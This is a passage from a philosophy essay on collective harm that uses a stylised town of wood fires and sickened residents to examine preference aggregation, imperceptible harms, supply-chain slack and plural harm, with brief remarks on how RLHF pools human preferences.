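He also allowed for hypothetical agreements. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the 1,200 people would lose about 0.83 units on average if all the fires burned, but would gain about 0.42 if 500 fires were shared out by lottery. She would therefore agree to the lottery, but an agreement to limit fires is no reason to give less weight to the wish for one. Neither Harsanyi nor Goodin would exclude an ordinary household's wish.

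### Putting the fires to a vote

The council can add up gains and losses only if it knows how large they are. A vote, for example between allowing all 1,000 fires and allowing 500 by lottery, records which option people prefer but not how strongly.

| Option | Each household | Each resident | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All 1,000 fires | +1 | −10 | −1,000 |
| 500 fires by lottery | +0.5 on average | 0 | +500 |

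If people vote for what is best for themselves, allowing all the fires wins by 1,000 votes to 200. Each household votes to protect half a unit and each resident votes to avoid a loss of 10, but every vote counts equally.

This ballot includes the better option, so counting each household's vote at less than one-fifth would now select it. In a town with 2,000 households, each vote would have to count for less than one-tenth. The right discount would depend on how many people were on each side and how much harm the fires did.

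Wojtowicz and colleagues examine a related procedure called random dictatorship, which picks one person at random and does what that person wants. They prove that it achieves only a tiny fraction of the best possible total in the worst cases, when a small group has a very strong preference and an overwhelming majority has a weak preference the other way. In the stove town, picking a person at random would give an expected total of −750, compared with −250 for tossing a coin between the two options.

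This matters for AI because reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard training method, relies on people's choices between pairs of responses. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, pooling these choices anonymously has the same average effect on everyone's welfare as answering each question by copying the choice of a randomly picked trainer. A strong preference counts for more only because people with strong preferences choose more consistently. If everyone always chooses the response they prefer, the strength of their preferences makes no difference.

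A good reason to ignore the strength of preferences is that people can exaggerate it. If the council gives permits to the households that value fires most, each household has an incentive to overstate its enjoyment. If every household claimed that its fire was worth more than 4 units, the reported total would be highest with all 1,000 burning. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that voting on each question separately removes any incentive to misreport, but it discards the information that would protect the residents. The council would do better to estimate the residents' losses from medical evidence than to ask each side how much it cares.

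The worst case may be uncommon in practice. Wojtowicz and colleagues applied their methods to people's choices about allocating kidneys, distributing donated food, trolley problems and responses from AI systems. In all four, random dictatorship lost only a limited part of the best total. In the kidney and food data, people differed mostly in the strength of their preferences and less in the direction. But none of these choices involved a conflict between people who enjoy an activity and people whom it makes ill, so the results provide little evidence about votes like the one on fires.

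The households might also vote unselfishly. Goodin argued that one vote so rarely decides an election that self-interest gives people little reason to cast it. He also argued that many people vote to take a moral stand. He cited a study of Thai villages, where people often voted on public works differently from how they had said they would, because the good of the community became more important to them during the discussion.

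In the stove town, 401 unselfish households would be enough to win the vote for the lottery. They would need to be only slightly unselfish, since a household would prefer the lottery if it gave each resident's loss more than one four-thousandth of the weight it gave its own. But they would need to know that the fires were making people ill, and the residents' health would depend on these households' goodwill at every vote.

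### Harm that never enters the total

Comparing whole outcomes protects the residents only if the council counts their losses. A council that consulted only the people who applied for permits would find 1,000 units of enjoyment and no harm, so it would allow every fire. In both versions of the example, the council would have to count the losses of more than 50 of the 200 residents before 500 fires ranked above 1,000.

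Even when the council asks, a resident may mistakenly report no objection because she blames her cough on the cold weather or cannot notice what any one fire does to her. Using Harsanyi's informed preferences, the council could count what she would want if she knew what the smoke was doing. It would then need to measure the harm for itself, as a joint test also requires.

Even a council that counts everybody can miss the harm if it decides one request at a time. The formula that Wojtowicz and colleagues use shows how. They measure a person's welfare as the average, over all of a system's decisions, of

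d × (p − ½)

where d is how much more the person likes one response than the alternative, and p is the probability that the system gives it. Suppose each decision is whether to approve one fire. The formula then needs a fixed number for how much that approval hurts the residents, whatever the system decides about the other fires. If the number is 0, the system approves all 1,000. If it is 2 units, the average harm per fire when all of them burn, the system refuses them all. No fixed number would make it prefer exactly 500.

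Including a running count in each request would help only if the system also accounted for how its approvals change the count, but the formula treats the mix of requests as fixed in advance. The formula does work if the system makes a single choice between allowing all the fires and allowing 500 chosen by lottery, because d can then include the whole harm. Adding up everyone's welfare can therefore give either result, depending on whether the system compares single permits or whole sets of them.

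### When small gains outweigh serious harm

Suppose the council avoids all these mistakes, but the town grows. In the step version, once the town has more than 2,500 households, allowing every fire gives a higher total than allowing only 500. With 5,000 households, each of the 200 residents still loses 10 units so that each household can gain 1.

Harsanyi's exclusion of sadism would protect the residents from 5,000 people who enjoyed watching them struggle to breathe, but not from 5,000 people who enjoy wood fires, even though the residents' lungs would be just as bad in either case. A utilitarian can accept this and say that the larger total is better, but someone who cannot accept it needs a further principle.

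A decision-maker could set a floor below which nobody's welfare may fall. Wojtowicz and colleagues show how to find the highest total welfare that respects such a floor, and prove that giving extra weight to the people who would otherwise fall below it leads to the same answer. In the town with 5,000 households, the council would prefer 500 fires if it counted each resident's loss at more than 2.25 times its size. For this one decision, it would get the same result by counting each household's enjoyment at less than four-ninths of its size.

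The two methods have different effects on other decisions. Giving the residents extra weight would also protect them from a new lorry route through the town, while giving less weight to wishes for fires would not.

When Wojtowicz and colleagues applied floors to the preferences of 2,387 people about AI responses, nobody fell below the chosen level, but average welfare fell as the floor became stricter. Without a floor, some people ended up worse off than if the system had chosen at random, even when it was maximising total welfare.

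Supporters of a joint test can accept most of this. A council can't tell whether a resident will fall below the floor until it knows what the whole set of fires will do to her, so enforcing the floor already requires a joint assessment of harm. If the council counts everybody, knows how much each person gains or loses, compares whole sets and has a suitable floor, a separate filter adds nothing. If it lacks some of these things, a joint test can still show that a set of permits would make people ill. That finding depends on evidence about how smoke affects lungs, not on whether the residents voted or how loudly they complained.

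### Losing weight because other people agree

Liberals who object to a joint filter are less concerned with the total than with how the filter treats each household. Suppose a woman has wanted a wood fire every winter for thirty years. For most of that time few of her neighbours wanted one, and the council counted her wish in full. Then stoves become popular, and the council halves the weight of every wish for a fire. Her wish is the same and her stove gives off no more smoke than before, but her wish now counts for less because other people's tastes have changed.

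Her opponents could exploit such a filter. Suppose 450 households want fires, which is a safe number, and people who dislike stoves submit 51 false requests. The group now appears to exceed 500, so the council halves the weight of all 450 genuine wishes. If the council instead held a lottery for 500 permits, it would refuse only one of the 501 applicants.

Sinnott-Armstrong appeals to a similar sense of unfairness in *It's Not My Fault* (2005), with the example of a noisy airport where he excuses someone who loudly wishes for quiet. He argues in the paper that no defensible moral principle obliges individuals to reduce their greenhouse gas emissions.

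In the airport passage that Vance quotes, Sinnott-Armstrong allows that there should perhaps be a rule or law against loud talk in airports, as there is in libraries. According to course notes on *It's Not My Fault*, he also thinks people might be justified in publicly condemning wasteful driving. His defence of the individual is therefore compatible with a rule that limits everyone.

In Vance's reply, the noise delays a kidney and a patient dies, which makes the remark harder to excuse. But his example concerns whether someone should speak when he knows what the noise will do. Even if Vance is right about that, it does not follow that an airport manager should give less weight to the passengers' wish to talk. The manager could count that wish in full and still ask for silence during announcements.

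The passengers might well agree. The speaker has just said that he wants quiet, and others may want it too but see no point in being the only one to stop talking. Goodin describes the same pattern in taxation, where people who each try to avoid paying would still rather everyone paid than nobody did. Asking people about whole outcomes can reveal this kind of agreement. It would not reveal any agreement in the stove town unless the households cared about the residents, because the smoke does not hurt the households themselves.

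### Keeping harm narrow

Another liberal worry is that a joint test stretches the idea of harm. McLeod and colleagues argue in their 2025 paper that defining harm broadly enough to include giving offence or expressing contempt would let the harm principle justify coercion that no liberal should accept. They add that offence is easier to fake convincingly than harm.

Their own definition starts from what living things need. Somebody harms a person by causing or prolonging either of two things:

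- damage to the person that weakens or removes an ability to meet his or her needs, or stops it from developing
- conditions in the person's surroundings that interfere with developing or fully using such abilities

For people, the abilities include those of a citizen, such as making judgements about justice. The definition does not require dramatic damage. McLeod and colleagues think it covers an attack on a city's water supply that leaves some people in slightly poorer health, even if they remain well off.

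Smoke that damages a resident's lungs and air that keeps her indoors both fit this definition. But the definition refers to the conduct of one agent. In the step version, with all 1,000 fires burning, no household's fire causes or prolongs the smoky conditions, because the air would be just as bad without it. If the definition is applied to each household separately, none of them has harmed the 200 people whose lungs are damaged.

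Supporters of a joint test can keep the definition's two kinds of harm and apply them to what the households do together. A neighbour who finds wood fires vulgar still has no claim, however many fires there are. The joint test is broader only in whose conduct it considers, whereas McLeod and colleagues were worried about offence and hostile attitudes.

A liberal can reply that this kind of breadth is dangerous too. Heating, driving and buying a phone all contribute to some harm when enough people do them, so a joint test could give officials a reason to interfere with almost anything. This reply is stronger against a test based on what would happen if everybody acted in a certain way than against one based on the wishes people actually have. If only 400 households want fires, satisfying all of them harms nobody, so the second test gives the council no reason to interfere. McLeod and colleagues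 also stress that preventing harm is a reason for coercion that other reasons may outweigh, so failing the test need not settle what the council should do.

If the council caps the number of fires and allots them by lottery, without discounting anyone's wish, the woman who has wanted a fire for thirty years may still go without one, though she would have had it if fewer people had wanted fires. The same is true of someone who cannot get a seat on a full ferry, and nobody thinks the ferry company has treated that person's wish to travel as worth less than other people's. The limit on fires differs from the limit on seats because the council chose it to protect residents' lungs, but even a narrow harm principle allows that kind of reason. The liberal objection is therefore strong against giving her wish less weight, but much weaker against limiting how many such wishes the council satisfies.

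## Whether a contribution too small to notice does harm

A council that limits fires to protect people's lungs needs to know which fires do damage. In the ramp version of the stove town, each resident loses 0.02 units for every fire beyond the five-hundredth, which may be too little for anyone to feel. If a loss that small is still a harm, a council that judges fires one at a time can detect it by measuring carefully. If it isn't, the council can find harm only by considering many fires together.

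### A dial with a thousand settings

Quinn (1990), in *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, described a man who wears a device that passes an electric current through his body. Its dial runs from 0 (off) to 1,000. Each week he may turn it up by one setting and collect $10,000, but he may never permanently turn it down. He can't feel any difference between one setting and the next, so he always takes the money. After 1,000 weeks he has $10 million and is in such agony that he would gladly return all the money to go back to 0.

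The man never accepted a noticeable increase in pain. In Parfit's example of the harmless torturers, a thousand people each turn the same dial up one step by pressing a button, and each can truthfully say that the victim noticed no change from his press.

Quinn's puzzle of the self-torturer resembles the sorites paradox. In the version given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997), one grain of wheat is not a heap, and adding a single grain never seems to turn something that isn't a heap into one. By repeating the step, we can argue that no amount of wheat is a heap. Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman think Quinn's puzzle is different, and that cases like it call for radical changes to the theory that rational people maximise utility. Elson, in *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, replies that their argument does not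 work even for the self-torturer. If the puzzle does rest on the sorites, it gives us no more reason to revise the theory of rational choice than the sorites itself does.

### Some step must change the answer

Kagan wants his triggering argument to cover gradual pain too. He argues that a series like Quinn's, in which no step makes a perceptible difference, is impossible. He doesn't rely on the idea that pain can increase without changing how the victim feels, which he finds hard to believe.

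Suppose somebody asks the victim at each setting whether he is in pain. He answers no at 0 and yes at 1,000, so his answer must change between two neighbouring settings somewhere on the dial. Because his answers are immediate reports of how he feels, Kagan concludes that he feels different at those two settings, and that whoever turned the dial from one to the other made his pain worse.

The difference between the two settings may be slight. The victim might hesitate before saying no, or report mild discomfort 11 times in 100 instead of 10. He could easily miss this if he compared the settings directly only once or twice. Kagan adds that the victim might miss it however often he compared them, yet still detect it by comparing each with a third setting. For example, setting 66 might feel the same as setting 0, while setting 67 feels different.

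*Self torture and group beneficence* (Arntzenius and McCarthy, 1997) makes a related statistical argument about Quinn's case. If the self-torturer tries every setting many times and records how often he reports each level of pain, the frequencies at 0 and 1,000 will be very different, so they must differ between at least one pair of neighbouring settings. Turning up the dial then increases his expected pain, which he should weigh against the money. But he would need about 15,000 trials at each setting to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between frequencies of 10 and 11 per cent, at the usual 5 per cent level of significance.

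### Nefsky's reply about vague boundaries

Nefsky answered Kagan in *Consequentialism and the Problem of Collective Harm* (2011). She argued that the victim's answer can change even if he feels no difference between the two settings. Spiekermann agrees and gives an example. At one setting, the victim says that it feels just like the last one and that he is not in pain. At the next, he again says that it feels just like the last one, but that he is in pain. Both reports could be correct. People also notice that cold water has become lukewarm without being able to say when it changed.

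Nefsky also questioned whether there has to be a trigger. Kagan had suggested that if a village overfishes its lake, catching some particular fish leaves too few for the population to replenish itself. Nefsky thought there might be no sharp boundary between a population that can replenish itself and one that can't. In another example, a machine displays only whole kilovolts, and someone raises the voltage by a billionth of a volt at a time. Near one kilovolt, a mechanical or environmental disturbance could change the display at any moment. Nefsky thought it would be wrong to credit the change to the last increase, since the display might have changed without it.

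The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell replied in *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013). He accepts that the phrase "healthy ability to replenish" is vague, but not that the number of young a fish population will produce is vague. Taking more fish gradually worsens the population's prospects, and the only thing unclear is when to stop calling them healthy. In the machine case, he thinks Nefsky confuses the last voltage increase with the one that made the difference. Given the exact disturbance when the display changed, there was some lowest voltage at which it would have changed. The increase that reached this voltage was necessary, even if it came before the last one.

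Chappell gives a similar answer in *Five Fallacies of Collective Harm* to a referee who argued that luck leaves no definite point at which overfishing ruins a lake. He says the point can depend on luck, and be impossible to know, but still be definite. In *Emergence and Incremental Impact*, he discusses Ewan Kingston and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, who find it implausible that adding one molecule of oil to an engine reduces the chance of a breakdown by 1 in 10²⁵. Chappell agrees that the first molecule may do much less than that, but says that later ones must then do more, because a full measure of oil does protect the engine.

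These replies are convincing for fish and engines, where a physical quantity underlies the vague word, but less so where the vague category itself may be what matters. A commenter on Chappell's 2013 post imagines two people with equal claims to millions of gallons of water, one of whom gets a single drop more. The commenter thinks this is not unfair at all, because fairness requires only roughly equal shares, and "roughly equal" is vague. Chappell finds this example more compelling, but suggests that each extra drop might make the division very slightly less fair.

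In *Making a vague difference*, Gunnemyr (2024) accepts part of each side's case. He argues that the leading theories of vagueness all imply that every case of collective harm has a threshold. On the epistemic theory, for example, "heap" has a sharp boundary that nobody can know. On supervaluationism, a statement is true if it is true on every acceptable way of making its words precise. Each way puts the boundary somewhere, so it is true that there is a boundary, although it isn't true of any particular grain that the boundary falls there. But he notes that these theories don't guarantee that anyone could perceive the threshold being crossed. If only perceptible differences matter morally, Kagan's trigger may do no harm. Gunnemyr also doubts that there is always a third setting that separates two that feel alike.

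### Parfit's thirsty men and Shrader-Frechette's risks

Parfit thought that pain could become worse without the sufferer noticing, and in 1984 he defended this with an example about thirst. A thousand wounded men lie in a desert, and people are pouring pints of water into a cart for them to share equally. Each pint gives each man a thousandth of a pint, too little for him to notice. If thirst can't ease imperceptibly, a man's thirst is at least as bad after each pint is added as before. Suppose also that "at least as bad as" is transitive, meaning that if A is at least as bad as B, and B is at least as bad as C, then A is at least as bad as C. Then his thirst is at least as bad when he has had a whole pint as when he had had a tenth of one. Parfit thought this absurd, so he rejected the assumption that thirst can't ease imperceptibly.

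Shrader-Frechette (1987), in *Parfit and Mistakes in Moral Mathematics*, agreed that people should not ignore such tiny effects, but she criticised Parfit's three arguments for counting them. Parfit argued that pain can change by an amount too small to notice, that we can add up the tiny effects each person has on many people, and that accepting imperceptible harms makes it simple to explain what the torturers do wrong. He had already conceded that he misstated the first argument, and the philosopher Bart Gruzalski had criticised the second, so she concentrated on the third.

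She mainly objects that Parfit's account is simple only because his examples are. He treats pain as the only kind of harm, and he leaves out risk. In his stories everyone knows what caused the suffering, but investigators can seldom trace a particular case of liver cancer to a particular chemical. She also asks how anybody could know that comparisons of pain are transitive if people can be wrong about their own pain. This last objection is weaker than the others, because if transitivity is part of what "at least as bad as" means, nobody needs people's reports of their pain to establish it.

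Shrader-Frechette would count any increase in risk as a harmful effect. A torturer who causes no extra pain may still bring the victim closer to the point where the next jolt will hurt. Scientists already reason about radiation this way. She cites an official American estimate that one rad of exposure causes about 0.0002 cancers. At that rate, exposing 10,000 people to one rad each would cause an expected two cancers, although none of them would feel anything at the time.

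Her proposal works well for radiation because the risk is of a disease people may get later. It works less well for the torturers. If the last button press of the day brings the victim closer to a threshold that nobody will push him across, it is unclear what he is at greater risk of.

### Which steps hold up

Spiekermann shows what is at stake by setting out four claims that cannot all be true:

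- Whether an act is wrong depends only on its own consequences, holding everyone else's acts fixed.
- An act is wrong only if it can be expected to cause harm that somebody experiences.
- In some cases, no single contribution ever changes what the victim experiences, although all of them together do.
- Every contribution to such a harm is wrong.

In 1984 Parfit was willing to give up the first claim. Shrader-Frechette gives up the second, and Kagan the third. Spiekermann thinks Kagan really gives up the second too, because Kagan replaces how the pain feels with what the victim says about it.

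Kagan is right that the victim must give different answers at some two neighbouring settings. His inference that the pain also differs is weaker, since the victim might describe the same feeling in two ways. But there is a better argument for his conclusion. Having exactly the same feeling is transitive, unlike being unable to tell two feelings apart. If the victim felt exactly the same at every setting as at the one before, he would feel the same at 1,000 as at 0. Since he doesn't, at least one step must change how he feels, even if he can't identify it. One could avoid this conclusion only by denying that there is an exact fact about how a person feels at each setting.

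Chappell responds to the further objection that a change in feeling doesn't matter if the person can't detect it. His example is someone so bad at introspection that even a fairly large increase in pain would not change what he reports. That person would still be hurting more, and it is hard to see why being bad at comparing his feelings should make that unimportant.

A council can limit harm without knowing which fires make a difference. Suppose that between 500 and 1,000 fires a resident feels 20 separate changes for the worse, each of 0.5 units, and the council doesn't know which fires cause them. Each of these 500 additional fires has a 20 in 500 chance of causing a change, so its expected harm to her is 0.02 units, the same as in the ramp version. A council that judges applications in turn can therefore still stop at 500. This approach would fail only if no single fire ever made any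 resident worse off, and Kagan and Chappell give good reasons to reject that possibility.

Much of the harm from smoke doesn't depend on what people feel. A doctor can measure a loss of lung capacity that the patient hasn't noticed, and the patient is worse off for it. Kagan accepts that imperceptible harms are plausible for parts of well-being other than experience. The dispute about pain matters more for harms that are entirely a matter of experience, such as noise or a hazy view.

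For anyone who still thinks that such harms can build up without a single harmful step, Spiekermann offers a solution that gives up the first of his four claims. It relies on what he calls minimal perceptible subsets, the smallest groups of contributions that would together make a difference the victim could notice. A contribution adds to expected harm, in his extended sense, if it belongs to such a group and there is some chance that all the others in the group will be made and some chance that none will. If a victim can notice two presses but not one, each press counts because of the pairs it might belong to. Once 999 torturers have pressed, their choices are already settled, so Spiekermann thinks the last may press too. He calls this solution only a sketch. It is close to a joint test, since it judges one contribution by what a group of contributions would do.

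Suppose each resident of the stove town notices only losses greater than 0.5 units. It would then take at least 26 harmful fires for anybody to notice. If the council applied Spiekermann's rule to each application in turn, it would refuse the 501st, because hundreds of later applications would still be undecided. But it would allow the last 25, because nobody would notice those fires even together. The town would end up with 525 fires, and each resident would lose 0.5 units that the rule doesn't count.

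### Slack in supply chains

A person's contribution can also seem to make no difference because suppliers don't adjust to every purchase. In Kagan's example, the butcher orders 25 more chickens for every 25 he sells, so each purchase has an expected effect of one chicken. In *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, Budolfson (2018) argues that real supply chains contain so much slack that the expected effect of one purchase is often close to zero.

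He imagines a man called Richard who prints paper T-shirts in his basement. Richard prints 20,000 at the start of each month and sells between 14,000 and 16,000. He sells the rest to a neighbour, who burns them in a stove. If he ever sold more than 18,000 in a month, he would print 25,000 for the next. The sale that took him past 18,000 would therefore lead to 5,000 more shirts. The expected effect of a purchase would be one shirt if the buyer had a 1 in 5,000 chance of making that sale, but anyone who knows Richard's business knows the chance is far lower. If monthly sales followed a bell curve with an average of 15,000 and a standard deviation of 500, the expected effect of one purchase would be about 0.00000006 of a shirt.

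Budolfson thinks meat is similar. Wholesalers and supermarkets always have some meat that goes out of date and becomes pet food or animal feed. Ranchers who lease government land tend to graze as many cattle as their permits allow, whatever the price of beef. Other ranchers absorb bad conditions by feeding their herds less. In his view, the size of these buffers matters less than their reliability. Someone who knows there will be a buffer at every stage can be almost certain that her purchase won't affect the farm.

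According to *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020), Nefsky uses this argument in a survey of the subject to cast doubt on appeals to expected value. Chappell usually replies to claims that a system ignores small changes by pointing out that enough small changes make a large one, so some small change must have an effect. That is true, but it does not answer Budolfson, who agrees that there are thresholds but argues that people often know they are nowhere near one.

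Budolfson is right that the expected effect of a purchase need not equal the average effect, as the T-shirts show, but it is less clear that meat is like the T-shirts. Slack reduces the effect of a purchase only if nobody replaces what the customer took. Suppose the butcher always keeps five spare chickens. He still has to order 25 more for every 25 he sells, so the spares affect when he orders but not how much. Richard's shirts are different because he prints 20,000 however many he sells, and the unsold ones are gone within a month. Budolfson describes ways the meat trade might resemble this, but he does not measure how often a lost sale leaves the farm's output unchanged.

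Economists have estimated how output responds when people buy less. In *Compassion, by the Pound* (2011), the agricultural economists F. Bailey Norwood and Jayson Lusk gave these figures for the United States:

| Product someone gives up | Fall in total output |
|---|---:|
| 1 pound of milk | 0.56 pounds |
| 1 pound of beef | 0.68 pounds |
| 1 pound of veal | 0.69 pounds |
| 1 pound of pork | 0.74 pounds |
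| 1 pound of chicken | 0.76 pounds |
| 1 egg | 0.91 eggs |

The fall is less than one unit because of prices. When somebody stops buying beef, its price drops very slightly, and other people buy a little more. Norwood and Lusk worked out the net effect from estimates of how strongly producers and consumers respond to price. In the standard model, if output changes by s per cent when the price changes by 1 per cent, and the amount people buy changes by d per cent in the opposite direction, then giving up one unit reduces output by

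s / (s + d).

For example, if producers respond three times as strongly as consumers, output falls by 0.75 units. If a fixed number of grazing permits determined the size of every herd, s would be 0 and output would not fall.

These figures do not refute Budolfson, because they come from a model in which output adjusts smoothly and are based on the responses of whole markets. Nobody observed what happened when one shopper left one chicken on the shelf. The figures are estimates of an average effect, which is also the effect a shopper should expect if she has no idea how close her shop and its suppliers are to changing their orders. Most shoppers seem to be in that position, so the figures are a more reasonable starting point for food than zero. A shopper who has evidence like that of Richard's customers should use that evidence instead.

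A person or group that buys for many people has much less excuse for relying on slack. Suppose 4,000 people ask a purchasing club to get them one of Richard's shirts each, in a month when he would otherwise sell 15,000. Judged individually against his usual sales, each order has an expected effect of almost nothing. Together, the orders bring his sales to 19,000, and he prints 5,000 more shirts the next month.

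### Comparing one fire with the next

Even if every fire beyond the five-hundredth does some harm, a council can't detect that harm by asking people to compare situations that feel the same to them. In the ramp version, suppose the council asks each resident whether she would rather live with 500 fires or 501, then 501 or 502, and so on up to 1,000. A resident who can't feel a loss of 0.02 units will say 500 times that she has no preference, even though she is 10 units worse off with 1,000 fires than with 500.

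In *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination* (1956), the psychologist R. Duncan Luce imagined someone who prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five. An experimenter prepares 401 cups, going from one cube to five in steps of a hundredth of a cube. The drinker can't taste the difference between neighbouring cups and is indifferent between them, but still prefers the first cup to the last. This contradicts economists' usual assumption that indifference is transitive.

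Luce called a pattern of preferences like this a semiorder. In the simplest kind, each option x has a value u(x), and a person prefers x to y only if

u(x) > u(y) + δ,

where δ is a fixed amount that a difference must exceed before she notices it. If neither option is better by more than δ, she is indifferent. Preference is still transitive, because if x beats y by more than δ and y beats z by more than δ, x beats z by more than 2δ. Indifference is not, because differences that are each smaller than δ can add up to one that is larger.

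If δ is 0.5 units for every resident, the answers depend on how far apart the council sets its options:

| Extra fires in each comparison | Comparisons from 500 to 1,000 | Loss at each step | What residents say |
|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 1 | 500 | 0.02 | No difference, every time |
| 25 | 20 | 0.5 | No difference, every time |
| 50 | 10 | 1 | Fewer fires are better, every time |
| 500 | 1 | 10 | Fewer fires are better |

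The total loss is 10 units in every row, but the first two surveys would not detect it. In the first survey, the 200 residents would give 100,000 honest answers. An analyst who assumed that indifference is transitive would conclude that residents are as happy with 1,000 fires as with 500. The council would also find that each extra fire pleased one household and that nobody objected. By allowing 500 extra fires on that basis, it would reduce the town's total from +500 to −1,000.

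A larger sample would not help, because every resident gives the same answer each time. It could help if residents had to choose and their choices were slightly unreliable, as the statistical argument about the self-torturer assumes. In a common model of such choices, the probability of choosing the better option is 1/(1 + e^(−v)), where v is the difference in value. For a difference of 0.02 units, the probability is 50.5 per cent, and the council would need about 78,000 answers about a single pair to have an 80 per cent chance of telling that from a coin toss. If it asked about 500 fires and 1,000 fires instead, more than 99.99 per cent of answers would favour 500, and a handful of residents would be enough. Letting people answer "no difference" and then discarding those answers could remove even the slight lean toward the better option in close comparisons.

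The council can therefore learn more from a few comparisons between very different situations than from any number between similar ones. It could also test the residents' lungs, which doesn't depend on what they notice. If it does rely on their reports, it should compare every option with the same baseline. Residents asked to compare each number of fires with 500 would first complain at 526, so a council that stopped just before then would allow 525 and leave each resident 0.5 units worse off. If it instead asked them each year to compare the coming winter's fires with the last winter's, it could add 25 fires a year and reach 1,000 after 20 years without a complaint.

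## Which preferences belong to the harmful group, and which give way

A council that limits fires has to decide whose wishes count towards the limit, and then which of those wishes to refuse. The first decision looks easy in the stove town because the example states from the start that the 1,000 wood fires cause the smoke. A real council would have to decide for itself which fires to count before it could share out the loss among the people who want them.

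### Fred Astaire and the smallest group

Once Parfit blamed a harm on people acting together, he had to say who belonged to the group. In his example of the two gunmen, the victim would have lived if both had acted differently. The victim would also have lived if the two gunmen and the film star Fred Astaire had all acted differently, but that doesn't make Astaire one of the killers. Parfit introduced Astaire in his poisoning cases. *A new principle of plural harm* (Jedenheim Edling, 2021) discusses a version in which Astaire is dancing near the gunmen.

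Parfit's remedy in *Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics* was to look for the smallest group of people who would have prevented the harm if they had all acted differently. The two gunmen form that group without Astaire. In the stove town, the same rule leaves out anyone who uses only an electric heater.

The rule doesn't pick out a single group when several tie for smallest, a problem Parfit himself noticed. In one of his examples, five people stand on a platform to lift a hundred trapped miners to safety, though four would be enough. The miners would have died if any two of the five had stayed away, and there are ten such pairs. In the step version of the stove town, with all 1,000 fires burning, the residents would have stayed well if any 500 households had held back. Every set of 500 households therefore qualifies, and each household belongs to exactly half of those sets, so the rule gives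 no way to choose among the wood fires, although it can still separate them from heaters.

Parfit later added that a group of helpers is too large if some of them could have held back without reducing the help. Someone who believes that a group is already too large, or would be if he joined, has no moral reason to join it. This is sensible advice for a sixth person at the platform, but a matching rule for harms would be bad for the town. In the step version, once 501 households have lit their fires, a 502nd would make the harmful group too large. Under that rule, neither it nor any later household would have a reason to hold back.

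In 2015, the philosopher Neil Feit proposed joining all the tied groups into one and counting the result as the group that does the harm. Suppose three people stand on a platform where two are enough to kill some miners. Any two of them form a smallest group, and joining the pairs gives all three people. In the stove town, joining the sets of 500 gives the full 1,000. A council would want this answer because it includes every household with a fire and nobody else.

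As Jedenheim Edling reads it, Feit's proposal has odd results in other cases. For example, shutting your finger in a door as a child and getting a parking ticket as an adult form one harmful group, because each left you worse off. Feit thinks a full account would tie each harm to a time, which would separate these two. A council can avoid the problem by naming the harm first. If it asks what damages residents' lungs this winter, it won't group a resident's leaking roof with the stoves.

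The harmful group is harder to identify when acts depend on each other. In a case from the philosopher Alastair Norcross, X tricks Norcross into drinking a slow poison. Its bitter taste sends him to a drinks machine, where Y is waiting for a victim and shoots him dead. He would not have gone to the machine without the poison, so X's act is a smallest group by itself, which excludes Y even though Y fired the shot. Jedenheim Edling instead proposes checking whether each act would have left the victim no better off if it had happened without the other acts in the group. Y's bullet would have killed Norcross even if he had not been poisoned, so this test includes Y.

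*Plural harm* (Carlson, Johansson and Risberg, 2023) argues that both proposals fail. In its example, a man with a terrible headache takes two painkillers. Either pill alone would have cured him, but two together also give him mild heartburn. He would have been better off with only one pill, whichever it was, so each pill harmed him. Both proposals let separate harms combine, so they imply that the two pills together harmed him too. Yet if he had taken neither, he would still have the headache, so the two pills together also benefited him. Carlson and colleagues think it is impossible for the same two acts to leave someone both worse off and better off overall.

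A doctor could advise this man without deciding whether the pair of pills is a harm, because one pill is best, two are next best and none is worst. A council can rank sets of fires the same way. Petersson (2018), in *Over-Determined Harms and Harmless Pluralities*, argues that even the two gunmen's shots together made no difference, because if they had not both fired, one of them still would have. Neither this argument nor his earlier doubt about the gunmen need trouble a council that can compare all the sets of fires it could allow.

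Testing acts only as a group can also hide harm that testing them separately would find. In *The Impure Non-Identity Problem*, Tomlin (2022) imagines a commander who orders 2,000 soldiers to lay one landmine each. If they lay 1,000 or more, families leave the area and so have different children than they would have had otherwise. Years later, each mine injures one of these children. Each soldier has harmed a child, because if he alone had not laid his mine, that child would still have been born and would have escaped injury. But the order as a whole made no child worse off, because none of the injured children would have existed without it. Someone using only a joint test for harm to particular people would therefore pass all 2,000 mines. A set of preferences that passes such a test may likewise still need checking one preference at a time.

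### What makes a fire part of the group

In notes for a missing section of his 1988 draft, Parfit argued that we cannot define a harmful group just by how its members act, because some of those acts may have no effect. Suppose 100 of the town's 1,000 households live beyond a ridge, where the wind carries their smoke away from the residents. They light the same stoves for the same reasons as everyone else, but they do not belong to the harmful group. To leave them out, the council has to know what each household's fire does. Parfit concluded that explanations based on groups depend on explanations based on single acts.

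He was right that the council needs facts about single fires. If it ignored the ridge and allowed only 500 fires in the whole town, it would refuse 100 fires that it could safely allow. But a fire belongs to the group because its smoke reaches the residents. In the step version, when all 900 fires on the residents' side of the ridge are burning, each adds smoke to their air, yet putting out any one of them would not make the residents better off. The council can examine fires one at a time to learn which households belong to the group, but it has to consider the fires together to find the harm.

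Jubb's *Contribution to Collective Harms and Responsibility* uses a similar boundary to decide who should pay for a harm. It counts people as contributors if it is generally known that acts like theirs can lead to harms of that kind. If factories pour four times as much waste into a lake as it takes to kill the fish, they are all contributors, and nobody has to work out whose waste killed which fish. One advantage of this standard is that people can tell in advance whether they are likely to count as contributors.

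Grouping activities by their smoke can also bring together ones with different names. Suppose the town has 400 stoves and 300 garden bonfires, each as smoky as a stove. A council that tested the stoves and bonfires separately would allow both, and the town would have as much smoke as 700 stoves produce.

### Wheat, guns and cannabis

American judges have long disagreed about which people's activities to add together, though for a different purpose. The Constitution lets Congress regulate commerce between the states, and the Supreme Court has had to decide when small local activities affect that commerce enough for Congress to regulate them too.

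*Wickard v. Filburn* (1942) concerned a federal programme that limited wheat planting to keep prices up. It allowed Roscoe Filburn, an Ohio farmer, to plant 11.1 acres. He planted 23 and said the extra wheat was for his own farm. The Court accepted that his effect on the market might be trivial, but considered it together with the effect of the many other farmers in his position. A farmer who grows his own wheat doesn't need to buy it, and if enough farmers did this, the price would fall.

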